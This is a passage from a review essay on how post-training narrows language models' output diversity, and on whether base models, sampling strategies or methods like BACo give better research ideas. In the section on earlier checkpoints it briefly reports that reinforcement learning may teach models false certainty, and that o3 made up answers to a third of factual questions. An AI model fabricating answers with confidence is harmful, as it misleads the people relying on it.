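Other studies do find that wording becomes less varied. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compared outputs of matched length and found that scores for wording and meaning both showed a loss of variety. The paper's own measure of variety fell at every stage from base model to finished assistant. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B formed 9.26 groups on average when sorted by shared word pairs, while ten from the chat version formed 3.58. The loss of variety in meaning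 is thus the more dependable finding, and it matters more for ideation because rewording a suggestion doesn't produce a new idea.

Karouzos and colleagues also made Think skip its reasoning, to test whether reasoning first was narrowing its answers. They concluded that this restores no variety, but in their figures for summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* news articles, variety rose from 0.091 to 0.220, close to the base model's 0.279. The quality of those summaries also dropped sharply.

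### How much of the loss is only removed errors?

A model that stops making mistakes will also give less varied answers, but that loss of variety is harmless. To exclude it, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct outputs only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, variety across all outputs fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the Instruct model. Among correct programs, it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. The second fall is about a tenth of the first, so most of the lost variety came from wrong code.

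Other tasks gave very different results. After wrong answers were removed, 57% to 64% of the loss of variety remained in mathematics, and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions, such as a required format. Research ideas have no answer key, so the same calculation can't be done for them without expert judges, and the trade-off between variety and quality has to be assessed another way.

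### Base models can be narrow too

The variety of a base model's output also depends on how the text begins. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) prompted three small base models for metaphors about time, hope and three other subjects. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time", the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they added "Sure! Happy to help." to the front, as a chatbot might start a reply, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river.

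Including three sample metaphors in the prompt also narrowed the results. But Fortier and colleagues had chosen clichés, such as life as a journey, and a list of clichés is most likely to continue with another one. Less conventional samples reduced the narrowing somewhat. A researcher who opens a prompt with a chatbot's greeting or a list of familiar ideas may therefore lose much of the variety they wanted from the base model.

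Fortier and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences the base model already had. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich, and the model still called time a river. They conclude that fine-tuning cannot introduce a new favourite metaphor. That is too strong, because the model did adopt an implausible comparison once they repeated it five to seven times. They also studied only metaphors in detail, and only for five subjects.

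Newer base models may have less varied outputs to begin with. *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that there is now so much ChatGPT text around that even models without RLHF learn to imitate it. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar in Qwen3, whose metaphors converged with less prompting than those of the other two base models.

### Which training causes the narrowing?

Supervised fine-tuning alone can cause most of the loss of variety, because a model that learns from similar answers gives similar answers. The Olmo developers fine-tuned Think on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. They then made Instruct by training the fine-tuned Think further on examples from more sources, and it regained much of the lost variety. This fits the idea that the choice of examples matters as much as the method, although the two model lines differ in other ways too.

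Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that a model's output became less varied as it was fine-tuned on more examples.

Preference training narrows whatever variety is left. It cost Instruct 23 points and Think only 4, probably because Think had little left to lose. For RLHF, a formula shows how much a small preference can grow. With the usual penalty for straying from the base model, the best possible policy gives answer y to prompt x the probability

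π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

where r is the reward and β grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose the base model finds two answers equally likely and raters score one of them 0.1 higher. At β = 10 the favoured answer gets 73% of the probability, and at β = 50 it gets 99.3%. The Conjecture post had argued that this penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy close to the base model's. That holds only while the penalty is strong.

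Reinforcement learning seems to have reduced variety very little in the RL-Zero line, but most of those models had not learned much. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One later coding run improved much more, from 2% to 67% on HumanEval. It kept its overall variety, but its correct programs differed from one another less than the base model's did. When the Olmo developers applied reinforcement learning to Instruct, it removed 37% of the base model's variety on the school mathematics problems. How much a training stage narrows the output therefore depends on how much variety the model has already lost and on what the training rewards.

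The narrowing therefore can't be attributed to RLHF alone. OpenAI did not use RLHF on text-davinci-002, and the Olmo developers used DPO instead. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF on questions with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one, always training towards one side. All three methods made that side dominate by default and made the models worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it. This training was far more one-sided than a real assistant's, but the results show that post-training can narrow what users can get by prompting, as well as what the model produces by default.

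Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Springer and colleagues asked pairs of base and chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, to write stories. The gap in variety widened with size, as larger base models wrote more varied stories and larger chat models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking the chat models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, helped but did not close the gap. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on the leading commercial models without their base versions, but they could repeat it on Kimi K2, which is far larger than the models tested and is available in both forms.

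## Does the added variety lead to better research ideas?

Nobody has yet shown that the added variety leads to better research ideas. Base models produce more varied text than chat models, but much of it is poor, and a researcher benefits only from the good ideas they find in it.

In a pilot test for *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the variety and quality of answers from a base model and a chat model. For each open-ended request they took from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, they sampled ten answers from Llama-3-8B and ten from its chat version. Sorted by meaning, the base model's ten answers fell into 8.13 groups on average and the chat version's into 2.58. But a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, gave the base model's answers a mean score of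 1.28 and the chat version's 7.62. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the base model's variety consisted mostly of different bad answers.

The test puts the base model at a disadvantage, though. Typing in a request is the wrong way to prompt a base model, and reward models learn from ratings of chat answers. The score also averages all ten answers, while someone looking for ideas cares about the best one.

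### How many samples does it take?

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, reason about new products much as Kees and janus do about research. The expected quality of the best idea rises with the number of ideas, their average quality and their spread. If quality follows a normal distribution and the reader always recognises the best idea, then

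expected best of N = mean + c_N × spread

where the spread is the standard deviation and c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose a chat model's ideas have a mean quality of 6 and a spread of 1, and a base model's have a mean of 3 and a spread of 2. These values are invented.

| Samples (N) | c_N | Chat model's best idea | Base model's best idea |
|---|---|---|---|
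| 10 | 1.54 | 7.54 | 6.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.51 | 8.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.24 | 9.48 |

The base model moves ahead when c_N passes (6 − 3)/(2 − 1) = 3, at about 450 samples. Reading that many samples of 150 words each would take nearly five hours. The number of samples needed depends heavily on the gap between the means. If the base model's mean were 5 instead of 3, four samples would be enough.

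Real readers also misjudge ideas. If their scores correlate with true quality at ρ, the expected quality of the idea they pick is mean + ρ × c_N × spread. At ρ = 0.5, c_N would have to reach 6 in the first example, which takes roughly half a billion samples. An AI judge could score more ideas than a person, but perhaps not accurately enough. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), three PhD students rated 20 research ideas, and an AI judge's quality scores correlated at only 0.31 with the students' average.

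Loom improves the odds of finding a good idea, because the reader chooses after every paragraph rather than only between finished ideas. Suppose an idea has five parts that contribute equally and independently to its quality, and the reader picks the best of eight versions of each part in turn. The expected quality is then mean + √5 × 1.42 × spread, or about 9.2 for the chat model and 9.4 for the base model. This takes only as much reading as eight complete ideas. It is the best case for janus's method, because it assumes that the reader can judge each part before seeing the rest, but a research idea often depends on one step that makes sense only in context.

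The spread in the formula is how much the ideas vary in quality, not in meaning. Twenty ideas on twenty subjects can all be equally mediocre. Terwiesch and colleagues compared ideas from GPT-4 with ideas from students on a design course, for products under $50 aimed at college students. GPT-4's ideas were less varied, but potential customers were on average more interested in buying the products. Because of this higher average, GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth.

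### Correct answers and working programs

When a computer can check the answers, base models given many attempts sometimes solve more problems than versions trained further. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt gave the right answer. The trained versions solved more problems at the first attempt, but the base models had solved more after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

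Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved, at least one sample contained correct reasoning. The researchers also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, and the base model still solved more problems at large k.

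Yue and colleagues' result applies less widely than it first appears. Only the mathematics tests used true base models, since the programming and image tests started from models that had already had some post-training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Finally, the tests used a program to pick out the one right answer among 128 attempts, which no program can yet do for research ideas.

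Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specified the form of the input but left open what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task from each model. They counted the programs that ran without errors and behaved differently from one another on test inputs. Every kind of post-training raised this count above the base model's. They found the same pattern in stories, using an AI judge to score quality.

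Among working programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models with only supervised fine-tuning. They still produced more distinct working programs overall because so many more of their programs worked. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that most of the variety lost in code was among incorrect programs.

Both results can be true because they come from different numbers of samples. Suppose a tenth of a base model's programs work and all of those are different, while nine tenths of a chat model's programs work but there are only 20 different ones among them. From 32 samples, a user gets about 3 different working programs from the base model and 15 from the chat model. From 1,000 samples, the figures are about 100 and 20. A researcher who reads twenty or thirty suggestions would therefore get more from the chat model, at least when the standard is as low as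 running without errors.

### What chat models propose as research

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared research ideas from language models with those in published papers. They took 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and for each one found four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of these earlier papers to nine models, which each proposed a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then classified the proposed and published ideas by research gap and by method, with seven types of each. On a sample of 150 papers, its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

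| Measure | Published papers | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that set out to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Ideas whose main method is to combine or unify | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across types of gap (1 = all equally common) | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Evenness across types of method (1 = all equally common) | 0.92 | 0.72–0.88 |

When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the ideas from two of the models and 2% of the published ones. People more often replaced a faulty component or separated two mechanisms that others had confused. Neither summaries of the full papers nor different prompts made the models' ideas more like people's, and letting the models reason first made them less so. The share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that aimed to connect separate lines of work rose from 50% without reasoning to 71% with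 it. Terwiesch and colleagues, by contrast, found that chain-of-thought prompting made product ideas more varied.

These figures support the complaint about chat models, but they don't show that base models would do better, because Chen and colleagues tested none. The published ideas in their comparison also had an advantage, since thousands of authors thought of them and reviewers then filtered them. A narrow range of ideas also doesn't mean that each idea is bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals scored slightly higher than the published ideas for identifying a precise obstacle, and lower for boilerplate.

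### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have asked experts to compare research ideas from a base model with ideas from its chat version. The closest is *Ideation Arena* (2026), in which experts choose between pairs of AI-generated research ideas and their votes produce a ranking. The ranking includes "base models", but the paper uses that term for models working without an agent system, and they include GPT-4o, which is a chat model.

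Shypula and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Padmakumar and He found that essays people wrote with help from a base model were more varied than those written with help from an RLHF-trained one. This suggests that the variety can remain after a person has worked on the text, but the experiment concerned essays rather than research ideas and did not show that the more varied essays were any better.

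A fair test would have to give both groups the same reading time, because comparing a fixed number of samples hides the base model's main drawback, the time it takes to read through its output. It would also need people who know how to use Loom.

### Earlier checkpoints and new mathematics

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* suggests that the best model for such work may be an intermediate checkpoint, a copy saved before the heaviest reinforcement learning. That training may narrow a model's ideas and teach it to sound certain, because "I don't know" earns no more reward than a wrong answer. The essay notes that OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. False certainty is especially harmful in philosophy, where the right response is sometimes that the question is confused.

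The essayist also accepts that reinforcement learning helps a model keep a long argument coherent and check its steps, which a researcher needs when developing an idea. It might make sense to generate ideas with one model and criticize them with another. All this is a hypothesis, and the essayist knows of no evaluation that compares checkpoints on open-ended work. The essayist proposes starting with open model families that come in base, chat and reasoning versions. Philosophers could grade whether each version identifies a false premise, weighs the alternatives and tracks its own uncertainty.

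Post-training doesn't seem to prevent new ideas altogether. The essayist finds recent models' prose dull and formulaic but notes that the same models are making new discoveries in mathematics.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to open-ended research, though. A mathematical answer is either right or wrong, so developers can reward a strange approach that works. They have no comparable way to reward a good research question. They could use an AI judge of philosophical quality to train a model, but the essayist expects this to pull the model towards the judge's existing views and narrow its ideas again.

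### Getting variety from a chat model

The simplest way to get more variety is to ask for it. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to make each answer stand out from others that the same task might produce. They generated pools of 150 stories, slogans or unusual uses for everyday objects. The instruction made all three models' answers more varied and raised their automatic quality scores, and it used about 10% more tokens. Having the model plan five broad directions first and then write 30 answers in each worked even better.

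In verbalized sampling, a better-known technique, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, hoping that the model will describe a wider range than it normally samples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no consistent gain over asking for every answer the model can think of. They scored 50 answers to each of 92 open-ended questions on a measure that rewards answers for being both distinct and good. The plain request scored 10.0% with Llama 8B and 11.0% with GPT-4o, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt scored 9.1% and 7.3%. In long lists, though, the answers are shorter and get worse further down.

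In Terwiesch and colleagues' tests, pooling ideas from several companies' models raised the variety of product ideas almost to the human level. In Liu and colleagues' tests, splitting 50 answers between the two best models raised the score from 23.8% to 25.6% on one set of questions but lowered it from 47.0% to 45.6% on another. Pooling may help less with research ideas than with product ideas. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given the same papers, produced ideas that were more similar to each other than to the published idea.

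A researcher can also try to increase variety by giving the model different papers to read. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues generated 45,000 machine learning ideas with ten open models, supplying eight papers at a time or none. For models released in 2025, ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas based on no papers. Ideas pooled from different sets of papers were 10.2% to 18.1% more varied than ideas based on no papers, with four of the five methods of choosing papers. The models' 2026 successors showed no average gain in variety from pooling, mainly because their ideas were already more varied without papers. Supplying papers improved the quality of the newer models' ideas more than it had for the older models.

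janus has found prompts that make chat models such as Claude write much as a base model would, which janus calls "base model mode". The evidence consists of janus's own demonstrations, though, and nobody seems to have measured how much variety these prompts restore.

BACo, the method that Wang, Yang and colleagues built after their pilot test, combines a base model with its chat version. Before each token, a rule decides which model writes it. In the best version of the rule, the chat model writes punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, the base model writes the next token whenever its most likely choice has a probability below a chosen threshold, because many continuations are then plausible. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text, mostly near the beginning.

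On chatbot requests, dialogue and creative writing, BACo improved variety and quality jointly by 21.3% over the strongest alternatives. Four annotators judged its outputs more creative than the chat model's for 80% of the prompts in one set and 62% in another. The base model seems to be essential, since switching between two chat models by the same rule achieved almost nothing. The rule for switching matters less. Choosing a model at random scored 0.451 on the main summary measure, compared with 0.474 for the best rule, although more of the random version's variety was only in the wording.

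Wang and Yang's group did not try BACo on research ideas. BACo needs both the base and chat versions of a model, so outside users can't use it with Claude or OpenAI's current models. Researchers can adjust the threshold to get more or less variety, but the rule determines the word-by-word choices, so they steer the content mainly by writing the prompt and choosing among the results.
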